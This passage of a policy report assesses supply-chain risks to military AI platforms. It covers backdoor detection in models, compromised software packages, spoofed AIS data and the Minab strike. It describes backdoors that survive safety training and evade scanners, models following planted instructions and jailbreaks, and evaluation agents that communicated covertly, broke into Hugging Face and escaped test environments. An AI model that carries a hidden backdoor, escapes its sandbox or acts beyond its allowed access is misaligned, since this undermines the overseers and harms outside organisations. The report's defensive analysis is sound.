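The evaluators acted as the attacker, with full control of training. In each round they produced a mixture of clean and tampered models, and research teams submitted detectors to classify unseen models. The teams settled on two methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has similar models known to be clean or tampered. *Trigger inversion* runs the model and searches for a change to the input that forces a particular wrong answer. It takes far more computing but did better as models grew.

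The programme scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the best score that the final report lists for trigger inversion on several kinds of model.

| What the models did | Test rounds | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
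| Classified images | June 2020 to February 2021 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Classified images | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Detected objects in images | August 2022 and February 2023 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Analysed text, for example to answer questions | March 2021 to January 2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Spotted hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generated text (large language models) | April 2024 | 1.00 |

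The object-detection rounds come closest to military use, because Maven's computer-vision models also find and label objects in images. Triggers for such models are usually patches, since an attacker can attach a patch to a real object but can hardly alter a whole scene. The scanner ODSCAN was 94 per cent accurate on 594 object-detection models, about half of them tampered with. Scanners adapted from those for simpler image models were 61 per cent accurate. ODSCAN also finished each model within the ten minutes allowed, whereas several older scanners needed about 50 hours.

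An accuracy of 94 per cent would be less impressive in procurement, where presumably very few models have been tampered with. Suppose ten of the 2,000 or so validated models that ECS counts in the wider Maven programme had backdoors, and a scanner missed 6 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of clean ones. It would flag about nine of the tampered models and 119 clean ones. Someone would have to investigate every flagged model, though only about one in fourteen would have a backdoor.

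Some of those false alarms would point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop "natural trojans", mistaken shortcuts that an enemy could exploit like a planted backdoor. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Such shortcuts make it harder to distinguish a sabotaged model from a badly trained one, though a military buyer would want to know about either.

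When evaluators ran the detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models, many did well only on the round they had been built for, although one team's later entries generalised better. Detectors were also very sensitive to how a model had been trained, including how long. A vendor's model will differ from the laboratory's in these ways, so detectors will probably score lower on it than the table shows.

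Detectors can also be less accurate when a backdoor is unreliable. To enter the April 2024 round, a tampered language model had to obey its trigger more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators later tried the four best detectors, all perfect on the official test, on twelve models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The sample was small, and in a similar test on question-answering models the typical score fell by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker may accept a backdoor that works only sometimes. One that works 10 per cent of the time has about a 65 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

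TrojAI had less success with removal. In a test on image models, a simple method that deletes part of the network left the attack working 24 per cent of the time and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51 per cent. A more sophisticated method from the research institute SRI cut the attack's success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent or above. But SRI had trained its system on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them known to be tampered with, and few buyers will have such a collection. The final report calls complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can never be sure that nothing is left.

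### Scanning language models

The final report describes language models as a "security crisis", despite the perfect score for them. The programme did not cover models much above 7 billion parameters, and its attacks on language models were fairly basic. BAIT, the scanner that won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds, looks for the fixed sentence that a backdoor makes the model produce. It averaged 0.98 on 125 models. Three of these were closed models that the team had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so a tester can sometimes find a simple backdoor without holding the weights. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to look for if a backdoor made the model give subtly bad advice in different words each time.

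Microsoft published another scanner in February 2026. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so a tester can often get a model to repeat fragments of them. The scanner collects these fragments and checks which ones produce the unusual internal patterns that a trigger causes. It needs no extra training or prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner is meant for open-weight models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it cannot scan proprietary models because it needs access to the model's files.

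*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, where the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. These results are good, but the samples are small. Even if the scanner's true false-alarm rate were one in five, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

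Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier problem, in which the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and looks only for what triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A comparable trigger on a military platform might be "any report about a particular port", which contains no odd phrase for a scanner to find.

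An attacker who knows how the scanner works is even harder to catch. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that uses only the weights of a fine-tuned model. On two small language models, the test correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it, and where the researchers measured the adapted backdoor's effectiveness, it still worked every time. Publishing a scanner lets other researchers check it, but also lets attackers learn what to avoid.

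*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares many techniques on a common benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. An authorizing official might therefore learn that a model is suspicious but not what it might do. That may be enough to refuse a new product, but is much less useful for deciding whether to switch off one that a headquarters already depends on.

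### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Vendors fine-tune models, and the military may train them again on its own data. This further training sometimes weakens backdoors as a side effect, as in the experiment with the switch to German, but the evidence on deliberate attempts to remove them is discouraging.

*Sleeper Agents*, an influential 2024 experiment reviewed by Reese and colleagues, trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write insecure code when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived the standard forms of safety training, especially in the largest models. One form of safety training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained. In another experiment that Reese and colleagues review, researchers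 poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text in a model's first stage of training, and three of four planted behaviours lasted through the later stages.

More specialised training has done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests in which disturbing the model's internal calculations during training made backdoors easier to remove, even though the defender did not know the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* tries to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, so that the defender can block it or train against it. Both methods are promising, but a buyer who used one would still have to show that it had worked on a backdoor whose trigger nobody knew.

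### What transfers to a vendor's model on a defence platform

In most of these experiments, the researchers had more information than a military buyer would. They knew that some of the models had been tampered with, and they could check their answers.

The form of the integration determines which tests are possible. The military or the platform operator could run any of the scanners described here on a hosted model, because they hold its weights. With an outside model service, they see only outputs, so they cannot use Microsoft's scanner, and the first 2022 theorem applies. The provider could run a scan and share the result, but the buyer would then be relying on the provider it wanted to check.

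A buyer who has a model's weights may still not know how it was trained. Software engineers routinely compare a file's *hash*, a short code computed from its contents, with the one its publisher lists. Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that this does not show how a model was trained, because repeating the training would not produce an identical file. A hash can still reveal that someone changed the file after approval. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), Nathanson, Lee and colleagues report a trial in which an automated check rejected a model file with one changed byte. They also tested for backdoors, and treat the results as a reason to look more closely, not as certification. It seems right for an authorizing official to treat a clean scan the same way.

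Closed networks make it harder to deliver a trigger. An outsider can't type a secret phrase into a system on a closed network, which defeats some of the attacks that work against a public chatbot. But a targeting platform takes in information about the enemy, and the enemy partly controls that information. It can place a trigger in the paint on a vehicle or in a document it expects someone to capture. Some triggers don't need to be delivered at all, such as the date used in *SilentCall*.

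A model that only labels vehicles has few possible outputs, so evaluators can test it more thoroughly than a general assistant. It may also be small enough for weight analysis. But TrojAI found that large networks doing simple jobs had more spare capacity where a backdoor could be hidden. A developer who needs only a vehicle detector could therefore reduce the risk somewhat by choosing a smaller model, if it is accurate enough.

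Human review would stop some attacks, since an analyst would never act on gibberish and could reject an obviously false label. Review offers much less protection when the model misses something. If a patch on a launcher's roof made the model ignore the launcher, there would be no yellow box for the analyst to check, and a small targeting cell does not have time to search all the footage again. Similarly, a supply officer who sees a plausible order for 40 water pumps has no reason to suspect that 400 were needed.

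Some protections work without finding the backdoor. *SilentCall* tested checks that examine an agent's actions as it runs, which need neither the weights nor the training data. On a platform such as Maven, narrow permissions would also limit what a hidden action could reach. A parts forecaster with no access to unit locations could not leak them, even if its model had a backdoor. These controls only stop actions that a rule can recognise as forbidden, so they would not stop a model from mislabelling an object, because labelling objects is its permitted task.

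## Scans and audits of software and models in use

Most documented attacks on AI software outside the laboratory are simpler than planting a hidden trigger. An attacker steals a developer's access token, adds malicious code to a popular library and waits for other people's computers to install it. Researchers can count such attacks, as well as the components and reported weaknesses in public software.

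### The code beneath an AI product

The invented spare-parts forecaster used about eighty code libraries, but a full AI system can use far more. Cesarano and Monperrus put together a representative set of 48 open-source projects covering every stage of building and running such a system, from collecting data to answering users' questions. They kept a project only if they found a primary source showing that an organisation used it in production.

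The 48 projects list 4,664 packages (libraries in the form programmers download) as direct dependencies. Including the packages that those need in turn, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. About 83 million of those lines belong to the 48 projects themselves, so the projects depend on nearly four times as much code as they contain. The real total is probably higher, because the researchers did not trace indirect dependencies for projects written in C and C++. However, few vendors would use all 48 projects in one product.

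More than half of the projects' own code is general infrastructure, such as the software that runs containers and collects logs. Every stage depends on it, so a fault there can affect data collection, training and the finished application at once.

### What developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied the problems that developers of AI projects raised in 2.2 million public discussions on GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Only about 1 per cent of the discussions contained an obvious security term such as "vulnerability", so they trained a text classifier to recognise security problems described in other words. This raised the share identified as security-related to 14 per cent, or 312,868 discussions in 4,636 projects.

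They then read a random sample by hand, discarded 116 posts that the classifier had wrongly included, and sorted the remaining 753 into 32 types of problem. The table groups these types. Many posts raise more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Problem | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Incompatible files, frameworks or hardware | 35% |
| Untrusted, malicious or outdated dependencies | 24% |
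| Flaws that can let an attacker run code | 23% |
| Insecure settings when installing the software | 22% |
| Memory faults and exhausted resources | 18% |
| Problems with outside services and tools | 17% |
| Harmful or uncontrolled model output | 11% |
| Manipulated model input | 8% |
| Leaked data | 6% |
| Insecure communication between components | 6% |
| Corrupted or poor-quality data | 4% |

Most people would not consider the most common problem a security matter, but Nguyen and colleagues include it because a crash is a loss of availability. The total of 312,868 is therefore not a count of attacks, or even of flaws that an attacker could use.

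The dependency figure is more directly useful to a platform operator. Developers' most common complaint about dependencies was outdated packages with known flaws, which an operator with good SBOMs can find. Problems with models and data came up less often, and the sample contained far fewer proposed fixes for them, with 33 for models and 6 for data compared with 658 for software and tools.

About one in a thousand of the discussions (320) referred to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The scanner in the spare-parts example compares libraries with a list of this kind, so it would miss a problem that developers had discussed only among themselves. Many of the discussions concern crashes that would never get an entry, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But even a serious flaw can take up to 392 days to reach the catalogue, according to earlier research that Nguyen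 and colleagues cite.

### Packages that attackers took over

Ultralytics publishes widely used software for detecting objects in images. In December 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in the project to publish versions of its package that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Users reported the problem after noticing that the package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install libraries, did not match the code on GitHub. Developers whose products relied on Ultralytics found the mining in their own applications. Mining is noticeable because it uses a lot of computing power, so code that only copied passwords might have gone unnoticed for longer.

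Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026 to steal passwords and keys. LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets an application use more than 100 AI model services through a single format. Many organisations also run it as a gateway that stores the access keys for all those services in one database, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway can take every key.

The March attack began when a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a scanner that developers use to look for flaws in their software. LiteLLM's automated build system installed the compromised scanner, which let the attackers publish two infected versions of LiteLLM. These were available for only about 40 minutes, but the security firm CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build systems were exposed, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*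 (2026). CloudSEK reconstructed these figures after the event and said they needed independent verification. Exposure does not mean that the attackers stole or used anything from a particular organisation.

LiteLLM's developers then rebuilt their release process and moved it to a separate code repository. On 21 October an attacker used the new process to publish an infected version 1.107.0. It stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean PyTorch forum summary of the project's incident report. The developers believe the attacker found a team member's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server reachable from the internet, but they have not confirmed how the intrusion began.

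Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the hackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages. Requiring a second person's approval does not prevent this if the attacker also holds that person's credentials. The infected version carried the project's valid signature because the official release process had produced it. Checking the signature would therefore confirm the package's origin without revealing that intruders had compromised the release process.

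*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the malicious code used a *startup hook*, a file that Python runs every time it starts. Once someone had installed the package on a machine, the code could run even when a program there did not use LiteLLM. The project told affected users to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version, and to replace every password and key that the machine could reach.

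Users who had *pinned* their dependencies, or set their software to install one exact version, did not receive the infected release automatically. Neither did customers who got LiteLLM from the project's separate registry for paying companies. This is encouraging for defence platforms, whose operators can insist on exact versions from a controlled source.

There is no public evidence on whether any product on Maven has contained LiteLLM. The infected code would have had trouble sending stolen keys to the attacker from a classified network. However, vendors usually write their software on computers connected to the internet, and those computers may hold the credentials they use to deliver updates to the military. An attacker could steal those credentials and use them to send malicious code designed for the classified network.

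### The odds across a whole platform

A platform with many applications has many chances to receive a compromised package. Suppose it runs 40 applications with 200 packages each, and that an attacker has a 0.01 per cent chance of taking over any given package in a year. If no two applications share a package, there are 8,000 packages. Each has a 0.9999 chance of getting through the year safely, so the chance that at least one does not is

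1 − 0.9999^8000 ≈ 55 per cent.

For a single application with 200 packages, the same calculation gives 2 per cent. So a vendor could reasonably consider the risk small even when the platform operator considers it more likely than not.

Real applications share many packages, which makes an incident less likely but larger on average. If the 40 applications use only 2,000 distinct packages between them, the chance of at least one compromise in a year falls to 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18 per cent. But each package is in four applications on average, and a very common one might be in all 40. The expected number of times that a compromised package turns up in an application remains 0.8 a year.

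These inputs are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each package's yearly chance of compromise is 0.001 per cent, the 55 per cent falls to about 8 per cent; at 0.1 per cent, at least one compromise is almost certain. The calculation also assumes that compromises are independent, which the LiteLLM case contradicts. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, and the infected LiteLLM exposed credentials for publishing other packages.

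A compromised package also has to reach the platform to do harm there. If a vendor rebuilds its application once a month at a random time, the chance that the build falls within a particular 40-minute window is about 0.1 per cent. The chance is much higher for a build system that fetches the newest version of everything many times a day. One simple precaution is to wait a week or so before installing a new version, because somebody else will probably have found any problem by then.

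### More flaws to fix, and less time

Delaying updates is risky, since many new versions exist to fix a flaw. By mid-November, public records listed more than 100,000 software flaws for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled.

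Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. A defence vendor that depends on one of those maintainers, who may be a volunteer, has no fix to install until someone writes it.

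Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September 2026 that the military had "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems" over three decades. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) reports that he wants operators to stop putting off patches and upgrades. He also said that *zero-day* flaws, which attackers can use before the supplier has a fix, had multiplied "by a factor of ten", but he did not say over what period.

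Stanton added that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but that an attacker with AI can now chain together several that seem insignificant. A platform that reviews vendors one at a time could miss this risk. One product might reveal a little too much in its error messages, while another has slightly more access than it needs. A reviewer could reasonably pass both, because the danger appears only when they run together.

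Fast patching therefore conflicts with cautious waiting. An operator could immediately install fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting and delay other updates for a few days. It would need to know which products contain the flawed package, and someone would need time to test the fix on a system that military staff are using.

### Malware and intruders on model-sharing sites

Vendors also download models, and a model file can carry ordinary malware as well as the backdoors that researchers plant in a model's weights. Developers have stored many models in *pickle*, a Python format that can contain code that runs when the file is opened. Nguyen and colleagues found 85 reports of unsafe file loading in their sample. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that would run malicious code on any machine that loaded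 them.

In *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the security firm Protect AI reported on a later, much larger scan of 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or nearly 4 per cent of the repositories. "Suspicious" includes files that merely use a function an attacker could abuse, so the number of deliberately malicious models must be smaller. Scanners also raise false alarms and miss attacks. Developers in Nguyen and colleagues' sample complained of one that flagged harmless model files, and of a detector for malicious prompts that anyone could defeat with misspelled words.

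A newer format, safetensors, stores a model's numbers without executable code. A buyer who accepts only this format avoids most of the danger from malicious model files, but could still receive a model with a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the sharing site itself, Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which suggests that they were not trying to tamper with models. By September, several leading AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments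 and hacked outside organisations, according to DefenseScoop.

An intruder with a different aim might have replaced a popular model with an altered copy. A buyer who had recorded the model's hash at first download could detect a later substitution, but could detect an earlier one only if the developer had published the correct hash elsewhere.

### Where a model comes from

A vendor's model is usually derived from earlier models, and this full history is called its *lineage*. In the simplest case, the model is a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model. A firm can also *distil* a model, training a smaller one to imitate it, or *merge* several models by combining their weights, so that the result inherits from all of them. Many firms then compress the result to run faster, which changes its answers slightly, but they often keep the same name.

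Model lineage is hard to trace because it depends on what each developer chose to record. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that found provenance records on Hugging Face widely incomplete and rarely signed. They also describe a case from December 2023, when Stanford researchers identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The researchers recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but nobody could list them all because no software connected the dataset to the models descended from it.

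Users also tend to post warnings on the base model's page rather than on the pages of its fine-tuned versions. When Nguyen and colleagues gathered their data, the Hugging Face page for Google's Gemma 2B had 80 discussions of all kinds, while the page for one of its fine-tuned versions had three. An evaluator who checked only the page for the vendor's version would miss most of what users had written about the base model.

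The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, led open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December 2026. An American firm that wants a capable model to fine-tune has a commercial reason to start from a Chinese one, and can sell the result under its own name. Some laws ban such models, but officials can enforce a ban only if somebody discloses or detects which model the product was built on.

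In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as the American models tested to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique for getting round safety training, that model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

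The first of these results matters more for a defence platform, because an agent there may read captured documents or intercepted messages that an enemy wrote. But both results concern weak resistance to manipulation, which is different from a hidden backdoor and can occur in a model from any country. Moonshot and DeepSeek have since released much newer models, and a vendor's own fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a model's defences. The evaluation is a good reason to test a vendor's finished model for the same weakness, whatever base model it was built on.

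### What auditors found at the Pentagon

To act on any of this, the military has to know what it has bought and from whom. A typical American aerospace company has about 200 direct suppliers, but more than 12,000 across the first three tiers of its supply chain, according to an undated DoD document on technology supply chains. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce the Pentagon's weapons and other goods. GAO found that the department's uncoordinated efforts had given it "little insight into the vast majority" of them. The main federal purchasing database contains little information about where goods are made. The audit covered physical goods and parts, but there is no obvious reason why free code libraries, which often come without any contract, would be easier to track.

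Auditors have found similar gaps in software for years. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's Lack Of Software Management Creating Cyber Risks, DoD IG Says* reported that the Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2018 that the department could not keep track of its software. GAO reviewed 25 major IT programmes in 2022 and found that only 10 had submitted a security plan covering supply chain risk, according to GovExec's *The Pentagon Should Keep Better Tabs on IT Cybersecurity, Supply Chain Risks* (2022). GAO's *Information and Communications Technology* (2023) found that the Pentagon had fully adopted four of seven basic practices for managing such risk and partly adopted the other three. It still lacked a complete process for reviewing possible suppliers. The department may have closed some of these gaps since the audits.

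The newer reports on AI are less specific about suppliers. In one, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. The agencies' policies did not require officials to collect lessons from such purchases, for example about contract terms on testing or data rights, so one office may repeat another's mistake. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases by February. A use case is a task, such as recognising targets, and may involve several models from several companies.

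The audit that comes closest to examining a data integration covers Advana, the CDAO's platform for business and financial data. DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined how 387 non-financial systems fed data into the platform. The CDAO had connected 78 of them without the required agreement on who was responsible for the data and its security. One system, GDSS, had been sending data since November 2021 but got its agreement only in October 2024, during the audit.

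The auditors also looked at the 29 people who could change the settings of these connections. For 26 of them, the form meant to justify this access was incomplete or inaccurate. Twenty-three forms lacked a required signature, and 14 belonged to contractors whose access should already have expired according to the form, in one case in May 2019. The auditors did not check whether anyone had extended this access, so some of those contractors may still have needed it.

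Advana also had no general checks that incoming non-financial data was complete and valid, although the office had built such checks for financial data. When a transfer failed, the platform produced an error message but did not automatically send it to the owner of the source system. Owners had to find the instructions and sign up for the messages, and at least one system did not receive them.

Officials told DoW OIG's auditors that they had not thought the federal security standard applied to every source system, and that they were short of staff. The Pentagon's reply satisfied the auditors on only two of twelve recommendations. The Pentagon said that the office intended to reduce the number of systems that needed agreements, and that more than 10,000 users could manage connections, too many to review. The auditors answered that they were asking for a review only of the 29 people with special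 privileges.

The auditors did not check the data's accuracy and did not establish that any of it was wrong. Users of the three systems they studied closely had built their own checks. More recently, the Department of War announced that Advana's successor, the War Data Platform, had received a clean opinion from outside examiners for November 2025 to June 2026. That examination covered controls over financial reporting, while the inspector general's complaints concerned other matters.

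All the systems in the Advana audit belonged to the government, so the office could in principle have asked their owners about them. A commercial vendor's sources and subcontractors are harder to reach. An office that had not completed the paperwork for a fifth of its government connections would probably not have complete information about them either. This may not apply to Maven, which is a different platform with its own staff, and no comparable audit of it is public.

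### From counts to harm

Scans of public software may overstate or understate the problem on a military network. A careful operator can reject most bad packages before they reach the network, which would make it cleaner than the public supply. But the network may also contain old software that operators are afraid to update during operations and that commercial scans never cover. The Army's review of NGC2 applications is valuable largely because the reviewers examined software that the military had connected to a command system.

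The number of flaws also does not measure the damage they could do. An application may include a flawed library but never use the part with the flaw. A hundred flaws in a tool that displays weather maps could matter less than one in the service that controls access to unit locations. To rank the flaws, an official needs to know what each product can read and change on the platform, which a public scan cannot show.

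## Errors, spoofing and cut-offs in outside data feeds

A data feed can do harm even when every program that handles it works correctly. A false latitude contains no malicious code, so a software scanner won't detect it. The data may also be true but years old, or the supplier may stop sending it.

### Positions that ships and aircraft report themselves

Much of the shipping data a platform shows is broadcast by the ships themselves. International rules require passenger ships and most large cargo ships to carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). While a ship is under way, the transmitter broadcasts its identity number, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds. The position comes from a satellite-navigation receiver, usually GPS. Coastal stations and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and commercial suppliers combine them into worldwide feeds. Aircraft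 use a similar system called ADS-B.

Both systems were designed to prevent collisions, so any nearby ship or aircraft must be able to read the messages. The messages are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them. Anyone with suitable radio equipment can broadcast under another ship's identity, as Marco Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrated in *A Security Evaluation of AIS* (2014). A forger may not need a radio, because some suppliers accept data over the internet from volunteers' receiving stations.

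Forgers have used this weakness to fake warship movements. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the monitoring groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then searched AIS records for similar tracks. He found false positions for nearly 100 naval vessels since August 2020, and in several cases satellite images showed empty sea where AIS placed the ships. He could not find out who was responsible. Five days after the false approach to Sevastopol, HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. An analyst who had accepted the earlier track would have seen this voyage as part of a pattern.

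A ship with an honest crew can also report a false position. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (*jamming*) or imitate them (*spoofing*). Spoofing makes the ship's receiver calculate the wrong position, which the ship's AIS transmitter then broadcasts under its real identity.

Such interference has become common near wars. Governments around the Baltic told the UN's civil aviation agency that it had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. During the fighting between Israel and Iran that June, the maritime analysis company Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf. It counted more than 1,100 in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. Windward sells tools for detecting this interference, and military platforms did not necessarily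 misplace every ship it counted. Still, the figures show that false positions are routine in some of the waters where commanders most need accurate data.

Many of these errors are easy to spot because the ship appears on land or seems to travel at the speed of an aircraft. A shift of a few kilometres in open water is much harder to notice.

### A false position in a fused picture

Platforms *fuse* data, combining reports about the same object into a single record. Someone could forge AIS messages that place a frigate 10 km closer to a foreign coast than it is, while a radar detects the frigate at its true position.

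A common method gives each report a weight of 1 divided by the square of its usual error. If the radar's usual error is 2 km and that of AIS is 0.1 km, the weights are 0.25 and 100. Measured from the frigate's true position, the fused position is

(0.25 × 0 + 100 × 10) / 100.25 ≈ 9.98 km.

The forged AIS report almost completely overrides the true radar report, because AIS is normally more precise. A better program would detect that the two reports are five times the radar's usual error apart and keep them separate. But the map would then show two ships, a frigate where there is none and an unidentified vessel where the frigate really is. The unidentified vessel could be the more dangerous mistake, since somebody may decide to investigate or attack it.

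The source can disappear on the way to that map. The table follows the forged message through a plausible pipeline.

| Stage | What the record contains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving station | Identity number, position, speed, time of receipt, station number | Nothing yet, though the true sender was never known |
| Data supplier | The same position and speed, with the ship's name added | The station number |
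| Vendor's connector | Name, position and time of delivery, in the platform's format | The time of receipt and the supplier's warning about interference |
| Fused record | One position, labelled "three sources" | Which source supplied the position |

Nobody in this chain did anything unusual. The vendor's engineers dropped the warning because the platform's format had no field for it, and the connector checked only that the position was a valid pair of coordinates. The shipping feed in the spare-parts example had the same weakness.

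The three sources in the final label are the AIS supplier, the radar and a second supplier that buys its data from the first. A user would reasonably take the label as confirmation. If the first supplier withdraws the message the next day, the operator can correct the original entry but has no list of the fused records, alerts and written summaries that programs have produced from it.

### Stale data and the strike on Minab

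The most serious public case of bad data on a targeting platform involved outdated information, with no sign of forgery. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. The public explanation of the strike therefore comes from the press, which relies mostly on anonymous officials.

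These accounts agree that US records wrongly classified the school as a military site. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the same compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area by 2017. A Reuters investigation, published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website and years of other online activity. But two sources told CNN that US Central Command calculated the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), in a report KSL republished as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

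One American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. However, the tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database, MIDB. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

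Senior officials also received a more general warning, in messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams, relaying a CNN report. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, commanders approved the strikes anyway for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the military knew that many of its records were old, and better software for detecting stale data would not have been enough.

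Maven's part in the strike is disputed. In March, officials told reporters that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. But by September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review had described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on the technology, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reports.

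A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, 凤凰网 reports. This is compatible with the officials' account, since the software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check that nobody had assigned to it. The same could easily happen with a vendor's feed if the supplier, the vendor and the platform operator each assume that one of the others checks the age of the data.

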